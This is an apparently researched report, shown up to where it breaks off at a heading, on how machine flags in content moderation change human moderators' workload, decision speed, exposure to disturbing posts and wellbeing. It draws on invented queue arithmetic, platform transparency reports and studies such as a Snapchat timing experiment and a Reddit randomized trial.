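# AI flags in content moderation: effects on human moderators' workload, speed, accuracy and wellbeing

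## What a machine flag is and how it enters human review

Content moderation means checking online posts against the law and a platform's rules, then removing them, restricting them or leaving them up. Large platforms receive far more posts than any staff could read, so software examines them first. When it detects signs of a violation, it attaches a flag, which is a mark on the post that often comes with a score, a suspected category or a highlighted passage. A moderator, or reviewer, is a person who decides whether the post breaks a rule. Users can also report posts, and many writers call that flagging too. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) uses "algorithmic flagging" for systems in which a program marks content for people to review.

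### The people who review

Some moderators are employees of the platform, but many others work for contractors, often in countries with much lower wages. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024), some Colombian moderators at Teleperformance, a TikTok contractor, earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, when moderators in the UK earned about £2,000. Moderators also tend not to stay long. In a talk published in Iyer's *Transcript* (2024), Dave Willner, a member of Facebook's original moderation team who later led trust and safety at OpenAI, put average retention in Airbnb's outsourced teams at about nine months.

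Nearly all moderators on Reddit and the chat service Discord are volunteers, and on Wikipedia ordinary editors do most of the moderation by undoing one another's bad edits. Volunteers can stop when they like and have no employer setting targets, so findings about them may not apply to moderators employed by contractors.

The paid workforce is large but shrinking in places. Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram, but *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports deep cuts to Meta's human teams.

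### One post, from upload to appeal

TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, describes how the company screens videos. Before a video appears, automated systems examine its images, audio, title, description and keywords. If they detect nothing, the video goes up without a person seeing it first. If they detect a possible violation with high confidence, TikTok removes the video automatically, mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity. Less certain cases go to a moderator, whose software can point to the frames that contain a suspect object. The moderator watches the video, considers the context and either removes it or lets it through.

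The video may come back for review if a user reports it or if the system resubmits it because it has gathered a great many views. If TikTok removes the video, the uploader can appeal, which sends it back to a moderator, even when the removal was automatic and wrong.

Meta's queue works similarly. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer works through an assigned list of posts, and the company routes posts by language and subject. Reviewers sometimes get extra context, for example about a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, and they can pass hard cases to specialists.

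Platforms often publish the share of removals that machines make. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. In the EU, 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 involved no human review, according to Social Media Today. By contrast, X's 2024 transparency report, cited in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), attributes 99.75% of more than two million hate speech removals to processes that needed human moderators. These figures are a poor guide to how much reviewing people do, because they cover only removals and leave out posts that a moderator reviewed and left up.

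### How a machine recognises a violation

Hash matching detects material that someone has already identified. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and the platform compares the hash of each upload with a list of known ones. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes two types. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so only exact copies match. Perceptual hashes are similar for similar images, so they catch resized or slightly altered copies but occasionally match an innocent picture.

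The best-known use of hash matching is against child sexual abuse material. TikTok checks uploads against lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and also uses PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing tool. Because no context makes such an image acceptable, the platform can remove a match without anyone looking at it again. Footage of an atrocity is harder to handle because the hash is the same whether a terrorist group posts it as propaganda or a human rights group posts it as evidence.

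Hash lists also depend on human judgement, which can be inconsistent. Willner recalled asking twelve Facebook employees, each with a year's experience, to sort suspected abuse images for the PhotoDNA databases into ones to report and ones not to report. Working separately, they agreed about 40% of the time. In Britain, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) addresses this problem in its rules on intimate images shared without consent. The first match against an unverified hash should go to review. After that, the platform may remove matches directly if it has enough confidence in the technology.

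New material has no hash, so platforms use classifiers for it. Reviewers label a large set of posts, say as "abusive" or "not abusive", and training adjusts the model until its outputs approximate their labels. According to Willner, the model predicts what a moderator would have decided, so it reproduces moderators' inconsistency. When the policy changes, people must learn the new rule and then label thousands or tens of thousands of new examples before the classifier can apply it.

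A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, can instead take the written policy as input along with the post and return a verdict with a stated reason. Rewording the policy changes the verdicts at once. Willner said that within a week or two of first getting access to OpenAI's GPT-4, he and a few engineers had it agreeing with his decisions more than 90% of the time, though this measures agreement with one expert. TikTok says it is starting to use such models, and Meta has used them for a second opinion before some enforcement decisions, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

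### Scores, thresholds and the make-up of a queue

A classifier typically gives each post a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts that look more like violations. A threshold is a score at which the platform's treatment of a post changes. Triage means sorting posts by score into those the system acts on, those it leaves alone and those it sends to a person. In a two-threshold example from TSPA, the system removes posts scoring over 0.99 and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review.

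The choice of threshold depends on prevalence, precision and recall. Suppose 100 posts in a set of 10,000 break the rules. Prevalence, the share of posts that are violations, is 1%. If a classifier flags 150 posts and 75 of them are violations, precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, is 50%. Recall, the share of all violations that are flagged, is 75%. If a lower threshold makes the classifier flag 400 posts and catch 90 violations, recall rises to 90% but precision falls to 22.5%. Reviewers then have to read 250 more posts to find 15 more violations. This is why Ofcom, in its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), expects more human checking where a platform tunes its hash matching for recall.

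If every flagged post goes to a person, the precision of the flag is also the prevalence of violations in the review queue. If a better classifier still catches 75 violations but flags 83 posts instead of 150, the queue shrinks by 45%, but reviewers see the same 75 violations, with only eight harmless posts among them. To reduce the number of violations they see, the platform has to remove some automatically or leave some up without review.

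### Five things a flag can do

A score has no effect until the platform attaches a consequence to it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) makes the separation explicit: one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a different system deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to reviewers. The possible consequences are these:

1. The platform acts without a person, as when TikTok removes a video automatically.
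2. The platform keeps a post out of the queue. In its account of how it prioritises review, Meta notes that its technology can settle a user's report by itself, sometimes by taking no action.
3. The score sets the order of the queue. Meta weighs how severe the potential harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation.
4. The reviewer gets a hint or an explanation. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested tags on the words of a post that name the target and carry the insult; Wikipedia shows editors a flag beside edits that are probably damaging.
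5. The flag changes how the post looks. HateBuffer, the experimental tool that Park and colleagues built, covers the name of the targeted group with a grey box and rewords the insults. In its full version, a click brings back the original.

Platforms can use a flag to remove a post automatically, give the reviewer a hint, reorder the queue or blur content, and evidence about one use is not evidence about the others. Automatic removal handles the clearest cases, which have the highest scores. Hints matter most for the doubtful posts that remain, and their effect depends on how reviewers interpret them. Reordering a queue that moderators clear every day affects only how soon they see each post, but if they never clear it, the order also determines which posts nobody sees. Blurring doesn't reduce the number of posts to review. Results can differ even within a single use: the tags made professional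 moderators at Snapchat faster, but a general statement of the rule did not. Testing whether AI flags help moderators therefore requires specifying how the flags are used.

### Workload, exposure and distress

"Help" for moderators could mean reducing their workload, exposure or distress. Workload is the number of items and hours of human review that a system requires. Exposure is the disturbing material a moderator takes in, which depends on the number of items and on their severity, length and vividness. Distress is psychological harm from the work, ranging from a worse mood after a shift to intrusive memories and post-traumatic symptoms.

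A moderator might review 800 posts a day, 80 of them violent. If the platform installs a filter and reorganises the queues, and the moderator then gets 400 posts a day, all violent, the workload halves but exposure to violent posts increases fivefold.

The numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible. Willner said that much of what moderators look at is dull "random noise" that breaks no rule. A good filter removes harmless material like this. Meta says its reviewers used to spend too much time on minor or clearly harmless posts and now concentrate more on severe, viral and complex ones. Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators were sent pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. One person's recollection can't show whether the mix got worse as automation grew.

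By contrast, TikTok reports that the number of videos its moderators removed as shocking or graphic fell by 60% over 2024 as automated systems took on more of them. This is better evidence than a count of all items because it covers the disturbing ones specifically. But it is a total for the whole workforce, so if the number of people assigned to graphic videos also fell by 60%, each of them removed as many as before, on average. It also omits graphic videos that moderators watched and allowed.

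Less exposure does not always mean less distress, either. In a simulated moderation task with 80 participants, people using HateBuffer rated the comments as less severe than the control group did, but reported no better mood and no less fatigue. One simulated session can't show how years of moderation affect someone. Some of the strain also comes from sources that a classifier does not remove. Willner listed boredom, poor pay and having to apply someone else's morality, and TBIJ found impossible targets and extensive surveillance at Teleperformance in Colombia.

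### The protective argument

Companies often defend automation as good for moderators. In its filing, TikTok says advances in AI benefit moderators' wellbeing "by requiring them to review less content". In a March 2026 post quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams*, Meta named "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work better suited to technology. Willner went further and called it morally urgent to get people out of the job. He compared improving breaks and pay to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could go in instead.

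Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Flags cut the number of items that people review.
2. Fewer items mean less disturbing material for each person.
3. Less disturbing material means less harm.
4. None of this costs accuracy.

The first depends on where the platform sets its thresholds, how many posts come back through reports and appeals, and whether managers use the saved hours to review something else. The second fails for the moderator with 400 violent posts, and it can fail less visibly when a platform cuts staff as fast as it cuts the queue. The third holds only if harm rises and falls with the amount of material, at least over the range that a filter can change. If a few terrible videos cause most of the harm, removing hundreds of mild ones will do little to reduce it.

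The fourth covers machine errors, meaning wrong removals and missed violations, and errors that the flag leads people to make. Over-reliance means following a wrong flag when one's own judgement, fully used, would have been right. For example, a reviewer might remove a joke because the flag marks it as a threat, when they would have recognised it as a joke using their own judgement.

Some uses of a flag don't need all four premises. For example, a tool that blurs images makes each one less vivid but doesn't reduce the number of items to review, so whether it protects reviewers depends on the third premise.

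## Workload: what a filter takes out of the queue and what it leaves

The argument that flags protect moderators assumes that flags reduce the number of items people review. They usually do, but removing most of the posts from a queue can still leave much of the review time and disturbing material. An invented example lets us follow each quantity separately.

### One day's posts, before and after a filter

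Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day and 5,000 of them break its rules. Moderators need 20 seconds for each of the 90,000 easy posts and 60 seconds for each of the 10,000 hard ones. If people read everything, the easy posts take 500 hours and the hard ones 167, for a total of 667 hours. With 100 moderators, each spends 6 hours 40 minutes a day reviewing 1,000 posts, 50 of them violations.

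The platform then installs a classifier with two thresholds. The system removes the 3,000 posts with the highest scores, of which 2,940 break the rules. It publishes the 87,000 with the lowest scores without human review, and 260 of those break the rules. The other 10,000 posts, which are the hard ones, go to moderators, and 1,800 of them break the rules.

Moderators now review 90% fewer posts. Their hours have fallen by less, 75% (from 667 to 167), because the average post takes 60 seconds instead of 24. They see 64% fewer violating posts (1,800, down from 5,000), but violations now make up 18% of what they review, up from 5%.

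The effect on each moderator depends on staffing. If the platform keeps all 100 people, each reviews for 1 hour 40 minutes a day and sees 18 violating posts instead of 50. If it cuts the team to 25, so that the remaining work fills the same working day as before, each sees 72. That is 44% more per person than before the filter, even though the team as a whole sees far fewer.

In general, the number of violating posts each moderator sees changes by a factor equal to the share of those posts that still reach people divided by the share of moderators who remain. Here that is 0.36 divided by 0.25, or 1.44. The break-even point is 36 moderators, at which each would see 50 violating posts a day, as before, and spend about two hours less on review. A manager who sets staffing by hours of work would have no reason to keep that many moderators.

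Exposure per person can also rise without layoffs. If the number of posts quadruples and the team stays at 100, each moderator again sees 72 violating posts a day.

### Two ways to shorten the queue

The platform can shorten the queue further by moving either threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that moderators correctly judge every post they see.

If the platform lowers the threshold for removal, the system might also remove the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in the queue, 700 of which are violations. Missed violations stay at 260, but wrong removals rise from 60 to 360. If the platform instead raises the threshold for review, the system might publish the 4,000 lowest-scoring posts in the queue without review, 200 of which are violations. Wrong removals stay at 60, but missed violations rise from 260 to 460.

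| Invented example | No filter | Filter | Filter that removes more | Filter that publishes more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts reviewed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Hours of review | 667 | 167 | 150 | 100 |
| Violating posts people see | 5,000 | 1,800 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Violations as a share of the queue | 5% | 18% | 12% | 27% |
| Violations missed | 0 | 260 | 260 | 460 |
| Posts wrongly removed | 0 | 60 | 360 | 60 |
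| Violating posts per moderator, staff kept at 100 | 50 | 18 | 11 | 16 |
| Violating posts per moderator, staff cut to match hours | 50 | 72 | 49 | 107 |

Automatically removing more posts takes mostly violations out of the queue. Even with a smaller staff, each moderator sees slightly fewer violations than before the filter existed, but 300 more users a day lose posts that broke no rule. Publishing more posts without review saves much more time, but it takes out mostly harmless posts. If staff were cut to match, each moderator would see more than twice as many violations as with no filter.

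By contrast, Meta raised the removal thresholds of its automated systems in early 2025, switched off some systems that made too many mistakes and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It estimates that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. How much each contributed is uncertain.

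Later figures are harder to interpret. Prevalence of the same material rose again in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes the rise largely to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that prevalence fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% after the company adjusted its detection technology. The third-quarter report also suggests that the invented classifier's error rate is optimistic, since only 2% of its removals are wrong, whereas Meta estimated that about 10% of its own were.

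Meta doesn't report how the higher thresholds affected its reviewers' queues. In the example, posts that the system no longer removes go to human reviewers, who would then see more violations. Meta partly avoided this by waiting for a user's report before acting on less severe violations, so some of them stay online unreviewed.

### When the remaining posts are milder, and when they are worse

The 18% says nothing about how bad the violating posts are. Plenty of violations are spam or scams that upset nobody.

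Suppose 100 of the 5,000 violating posts in the example show extreme gore. Before the filter, each of the 100 moderators saw one a day on average. Gore is often easy for a machine to recognise, so the system might remove 90 of these posts and leave ten for people. With a staff of 25, each moderator would then see one every two and a half days on average, even though violations made up more of the queue.

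But the platform might require a person to check every suspected case of extreme violence, perhaps because some of the footage is evidence of a crime or shows someone who still needs help. Then all 100 posts reach the queue, and the 25 moderators each see four a day. Ofcom's draft rule on unverified hashes of intimate images has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Prioritising by severity, as Meta does, also has a similar effect when moderators can't finish the queue, because they always see the worst posts before the mild ones.

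Designs that use language models tend to send moderators the doubtful cases instead. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a division in which the model handles easy cases quickly and people get those that depend on contested values, cultural context or unclear intent. A beheading video is rarely a doubtful case, so a queue built this way could contain less gore and more slurs, threats that may be jokes and borderline sexual images. Almost every post in it would need thought.

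Posts that break no rule can be unpleasant too. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of them, in samples covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were also violent, meaning they called for physical harm or made direct threats.

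The best available classifier for each language placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of tweets by score. A moderator who read only that slice would find hate in roughly 4.5% of tweets, about 16 times as often as in a random sample. Much of the rest would also be unpleasant to read. Among the top 0.5% by score, 38% of tweets were offensive but not hateful, meaning they were profane or abusive but attacked no protected group. A measure of exposure that counts only violations leaves out all of these tweets.

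People remain in the process because no threshold in the same data gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, a language model, for a yes or no answer, and it found most of the hate only by flagging a great many innocent tweets. Newer models may do better, but the human annotators agreed only moderately on where offensive language becomes hate, which limits how well any classifier can match their labels.

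### Where real queues begin

The 90% fall in the example assumes that people would read every post if there were no filter. Large platforms can't do that, so their reviewers start from user reports and machine detections. Some detections add to the queue because they flag posts that no user would have reported.

Meta says it uses language models to remove posts from review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rule. This resembles switching from the ordinary filter in the table to the one that publishes more. In the table, that switch cuts both posts reviewed and hours by 40%, but it cuts the number of violating posts that people see by only 11%.

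If moderators never reach the end of the queue, a better filter may not shorten their day at all. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system. The number of tweets that a language team can settle in a day is

*N* = *M* × *r* × *h* / *k*,

where *M* is the number of moderators, *r* the tweets each reviews per hour, *h* the hours each works per day and *k* the number of people who review each tweet. They assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight-hour days and three reviewers per tweet, so each moderator accounts for about 267 decisions a day. The team starts with the tweets that score highest and continues until its hours run out.

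With the moderator numbers the company reported in 2023, this covered from about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish to 25% in German. Tonneau and colleagues also tested ranking tweets by both hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and reposts in the first ten minutes). With this ranking, timely removal would have prevented an average of 24.5% of all engagement with hate across six languages. Reaching a similar level in Arabic required at least ten times as many moderators as in German.

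The classifier has no effect on *N*. If it improves, the same moderators work the same hours and find more hate. That is good for users and is the reason to build such a system, but the first premise of the protective argument fails because each moderator is exposed to more hate with no reduction in workload.

The workload also depends on *k*, the number of reviewers per post. Tonneau and colleagues chose three to reduce human error, and they note that many platforms use one. In the invented example, three reviewers per post would turn 1,800 violating posts into 5,400 viewings, more than the 5,000 with no filter and one reviewer per post, and the 167 hours would become 500. Extra reviewers can therefore cancel the whole reduction in exposure, and whether they are worth it depends on how many errors they catch.

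### How much review language models could save

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few triage studies that report what share of items still needs a person. The researchers, from the company Zefr and two Israeli universities, had language models judge posts, then trained a small second model to predict whether each verdict was right. The second model uses the probabilities the language model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. If the predicted chance of a correct verdict falls below a threshold, the item goes to a person.

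The method sent people 16% to 26% of items in a set of English texts, depending on the language model, and 5% to 27% of short videos in 12 languages. With GPT-4o-mini on the texts, it sent them 148 items, compared with 331 for the best simple cut-off on the model's own probabilities. The estimated total cost of reviews and errors fell from $132 to $38.

The low figures look less impressive beside the number of errors the method missed. Each video test contained 45 wrong verdicts among about 300. With one of the Gemini models, the method escalated only 15 videos, so it missed at least 30 of the 45 errors. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so the method often had reason to let a doubtful verdict stand. A platform that considered errors ten times as costly as reviews would escalate more.

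These tests used stored data and models that are now well behind the best. No moderator reviewed the escalated items, so the shares are of items, not hours. If a model escalates 20 posts out of 100, and each takes a person three times as long to review as one of the other 80, reviewing all 100 would take as long as reviewing 140 ordinary posts. The 20 escalated posts would account for 60 of those 140, so people would review 80% fewer posts but spend only about 57% fewer hours.

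Some very large percentages in this literature measure something other than moderators' workload. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok system whose first stage uses little computing power. It compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones and discards 97.5% of traffic. A large model then examines the rest. The 97.5% is a saving in computing, since the alternative was to run the large model on every video. In a live experiment on 12 kinds of violation, the system increased the volume of moderation actions by 41%.

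Wang and colleagues don't report how many hours people spent on review, which could have fallen or risen. Reviewers had less to do if the extra actions replaced decisions that people used to make. But if the extra actions were against violations that nobody had caught before, they saved reviewers no time and may have added some appeals. The same uncertainty applies to *UNIVID* (2026), which reports 11.5% more violations found after a video platform added a new model to its risk filter.

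### A randomized trial on Reddit

The best field evidence on volume comes from *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024), which tested a Reddit feature that checks a post while the user is still drafting it. Volunteer moderators write the rules as text patterns. For example, in a community where every title must be a question, the feature can block a draft whose title doesn't end in a question mark and tell the user why.

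The trial ran for 63 days in 2023 in 33 communities. The researchers randomly gave the feature to about half of 97,616 people who started a post, and followed each person for 28 days. Those who had it submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts stayed up. Users without the feature submitted 53,500 posts, of which about 30,200 came down, compared with 46,500 submitted and about 22,000 taken down among users who had it.

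Three results bear on moderators' work:

- Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based removal tool, fell by 34.9%.
- Reports from other users fell by 9.4%.
- Removals by the moderators themselves did not change significantly. The estimate was a rise of 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.7% to a rise of 7.2%.

Moderators spend time checking both reports and AutoModerator's removals, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the workload fell. This is reasonable, although they counted items, not time. The result also resembles the invented queue. The feature prevented violations that a written pattern can catch, many of which AutoModerator would have removed anyway, but about as many posts as before still needed a moderator to decide to remove them.

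Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out in that last result. Some users may have given up when they saw that their post was not allowed, while others may have learned which word triggered the rule and disguised it, so that the post got past both the feature and AutoModerator and a person had to deal with it. Among users who submitted a post, those with the feature had 17.7% more posts removed by moderators, which fits this explanation. That comparison is weaker evidence than the main trial because the feature itself influenced who submitted a post.

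The trial tested written rules, so it provides little evidence about learned classifiers. It also ran only on desktop computers and in communities that had volunteered. A classifier that warned people about drafts could cover rules like "be kind", which no text pattern can express, and might be harder to evade. It would also block some innocent drafts for reasons that moderators could not inspect or correct. The trial does show that a platform can reduce moderators' work by preventing violations as well as by sorting them. Prevention also keeps anyone from being exposed to the violation.

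### Quotas, and what becomes of the time saved

Paid moderators usually have targets, often set as a number of items per shift. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). The moderators routinely had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That allows about 19 seconds per item without breaks.

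*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), an article about the research, describes how moderators coped. They had to be at least 95% accurate, and a message in one work group told freelancers who couldn't meet the targets that they could leave, so they took the quick items first. On one platform, removing a post took two steps and reducing its visibility took four. A moderator there skipped the posts marked for reduced visibility, which stayed up unchanged until a colleague dealt with them. Others reduced long guidelines to a short list of obvious violations, or deleted whatever words the software had highlighted.

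Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and Chatterjee and colleagues did not compare workplaces with and without filters. But the habits are relevant to any filtered queue, because a filter removes the quick items that people rely on to meet a target.

In the invented example, the quota set before the filter is too high for the new queue. Reviewing 1,000 posts a day took a moderator 6 hours 40 minutes before the filter and would take 16 hours 40 minutes afterwards. Meeting the old quota in the old hours would leave 24 seconds per post, when posts now need 60 on average. A manager who looked only at the number of posts would also conclude that ten moderators were enough. With ten, each would see 180 violating posts a day, up from 50 before the filter.

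Reported quotas vary. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Paul Barrett that gives 600 to 800 items a day. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of research by the labour rights group Equidem, gives 700 to 1,000 cases per shift in Colombia and Kenya, with 7 to 12 seconds for each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only 3 hours 20 minutes, which is less than a full shift. Loading, notes and other tasks may take up the rest, or the figures may come from different jobs. Equidem's research draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*.

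Equidem's interviewees described pay cuts and lost bonuses for falling short, and bonuses could make up as much as 70% of a worker's pay. Workers under that pressure have a strong reason not to spend a minute on a hard post, even if the filter has saved the company a lot of time.

Managers therefore decide whether saved time becomes rest, and there is little evidence that they choose rest. Meta uses the freed capacity to review other content that is more likely to violate its rules. Other companies have cut staff. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) describes regulation of algorithmic management, in which software assigns and controls work, as still new in the Global South, so moderators in India or Kenya may have little legal protection against such decisions.

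Chatterjee and colleagues suggest changes to the tools, such as giving every enforcement action the same number of steps and creating a separate queue for each type of violation. Equal steps would remove one reason to delete a post when reducing its visibility would be enough. Separate queues would probably speed up decisions, but moderators assigned to the graphic violence queue would see little else unless the platform rotated them.

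The platform could also change the quota. A target in hours, or one that gave more credit for hard posts, would adjust as the filter changed the mix of posts. In the example, the fair equivalent of 1,000 posts a day would be 400. Moderators would then have enough time for each decision, but each of the 25 would still see 72 violating posts a day. To keep that number at 50, the platform would also need a daily limit on violating posts and 11 moderators beyond the 25 needed to cover the hours of work.

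## Speed: how flags change the time a decision takes

A quota assumes that each decision takes a certain time, and one argument for flags is that they shorten it. But "faster moderation" can refer to three different quantities:

- **Seconds per decision** is the time between a post appearing on a reviewer's screen and the verdict.
- **Hours per queue** is the total staff time that a set of posts requires.
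- **Time to removal** is how long a harmful post stays up, counted from the moment the user posts it.

A change that improves one of these measures can make another worse. The hypothetical filter in the workload section cut review hours but made the average decision slower. Waiting for a user's report before acting on milder violations, as Meta now does, saves review hours but leaves those posts up for longer.

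*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system with a similar trade-off. A model labels each video, and the system accepts the label immediately if the model is confident. Otherwise a person labels the video too, and if the two disagree, a second person settles it by majority. Confident labels need no staff time, but a disputed video may have to wait for two people in turn.

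### Timing moderators at Snapchat

The best evidence on seconds per decision is the Snapchat experiment. Calabrese and colleagues asked 25 of the company's professional moderators to judge 2,400 English text posts each, in three settings of 800 posts:

1. The moderator saw only the post.
2. The moderator saw the post and the general rule that it supposedly broke.
3. The moderator saw the post with coloured tags on the passages that supposedly broke the rule.

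For a post comparing immigrants to parasites, the second setting would add a sentence about dehumanising comparisons with insects. The third would tag "immigrants" as the target and the insult as a dehumanising comparison.

In each setting, 90% of the posts were hateful and 10% broke no rule. If a setting included explanations, they were correct for 80% of the posts, wrong for another 10% that were hateful, and implied a violation for the 10% that broke no rule. The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the blocks of posts between them. They also told the moderators they were being timed.

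Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds per post. The tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, after adjustment for post length and each moderator's usual pace. The standard error was 0.32 seconds, so the true saving is probably between 0.7 and 2 seconds. Showing the rule changed the time by 0.02 seconds, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy did not change significantly in either setting, even on posts with wrong explanations.

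The effect varied a lot between moderators:

| Compared with the post alone | Significantly faster | No significant change | Significantly slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 5 moderators | 13 | 7 |
| Tagged passages | 9 moderators | 13 | 3 |

The differences in speed between moderators were also far larger than any change the tags made to average times. When moderators saw only the post, the fastest took 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest took 45.03.

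All three moderators who were slower with tags had started with the tagged setting. Almost half of the 25 said the posts differed from their usual work, for example in slang and topics, so Calabrese and colleagues suspect that people needed time to adjust during their first 800 posts, whatever the setting. A slow start can't explain the time saved with tags, because the tagged setting came first for nine moderators and each of the other two for eight, which would slightly reduce the measured saving.

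The rule may not have helped because experienced moderators already know the policy. In the survey afterwards, 80% of them said they looked at the rule only when in doubt, while 60% used the tags consistently. They also said they still had to read the whole post for context, which limits how much time any highlighting can save.

Human annotators wrote the tags. The best model then available for producing them had an F1 score of about 53%, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100%. Calabrese and colleagues therefore measured what moderators would gain from a much better model than any available in 2024. Today's language models may come close to that standard, but their tags could still save less than 1.34 seconds if the models make more mistakes than the annotators did, or mistakes that are harder to spot.

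Saving 1.34 seconds per post frees about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. If the employer raises the quota to fill that time, the moderator reviews, and is exposed to, about 8% more posts.

Seconds per decision also can't be converted directly into hours of work. A moderator who took 18 seconds per decision would make almost 200 decisions an hour, about twice the pace that Tonneau and colleagues derive from reported daily totals. Images and videos take longer than text, which accounts for some of the gap, but moderators also have other tasks in a shift, and a flag that speeds up decisions doesn't shorten those.

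### What it costs to check a suggestion

A suggestion saves time only if reading and checking it takes less time than the work it replaces. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, analysed this for a different job: drawing a box around every face in a video so that software can blur it. An annotator who gets suggested boxes from an AI can do three things:

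- **Accept** a correct box, which takes no clicks.
- **Reject** a false one, which takes two clicks even if the box runs through hundreds of frames.
- **Solve** a case that the AI got wrong or missed, by drawing the box and adjusting it from frame to frame. The number of clicks grows with the number of frames.

Rejecting a suggested box takes so much less work than making one by hand that an AI should suggest too many boxes rather than too few. To test this, researchers divided 78 professional annotators into three groups of 26 and gave every group the same 24 half-minute videos. One group worked by hand. The second had a "restrained" AI, which used only face detections with a confidence of at least 0.8. The third had a "zealous" AI, which considered detections with a confidence as low as 0.01 and then removed duplicates and very brief detections.

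Working by hand took an average of 1.05 hours per video. The restrained AI cut this by 13%, to 0.91 hours, and the zealous AI cut it by 30%, to 0.73 hours. Both AI groups also did better work than the group without AI. On easy videos, with about one face at a time, neither AI saved a significant amount of time.

The two AIs also used different software to follow faces between frames. Xu and colleagues had designed the zealous AI's software around problems they had seen annotators struggle with, which probably explains some of that AI's advantage.

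The researchers then took the AI away and gave everyone 12 more videos. People who had used the restrained AI were slower than the other two groups, mainly because the novices among them struggled with the hard videos. People who had used the zealous AI were as fast as those who had never had help. If something similar happens in moderation, a tool that speeds up new reviewers could leave them slower when it breaks down or when they move to a queue without it.

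A moderator usually has to read the post and consider its context before accepting or rejecting a flag, and that is most of the work. A flag can shorten the search for the passage or frame that may break a rule. We therefore expect flags to save little time on short posts and more on long videos, where finding the relevant moment takes up more of the time.

The average saving per post can be written as

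*saving* = *p* × *s* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *e*,

where *p* is the share of hints that are right, *s* the seconds that a right hint saves, *c* the seconds it takes to read any hint and *e* the extra seconds that a wrong one costs. Suppose *s* is 6, *c* is 2 and *e* is 4. If 80% of hints are right, they save 2 seconds per post. At 60% they save nothing, and at 30% they cost 3 seconds.

Some moderators report error rates well into the harmful range. Bloomberg interviewed 13 working moderators for *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (The Star, 2025), and 12 of them said that their AI tools made the job harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said that about 80% of the suggestions don't match and that "We don't even look at them". Another moderator, Kevin, put the failure rate at up to 70%. He described one kind of error in which the system points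 to the low fuel gauge on a dashboard instead of the speedometer showing 200 kilometres per hour.

These are estimates from a small group that may not be typical. Kadenova loses almost no time to the hints because she ignores them, while a bad tool slows Kevin much more because he corrects its hints.

### Suggestions that replace work and suggestions that add it

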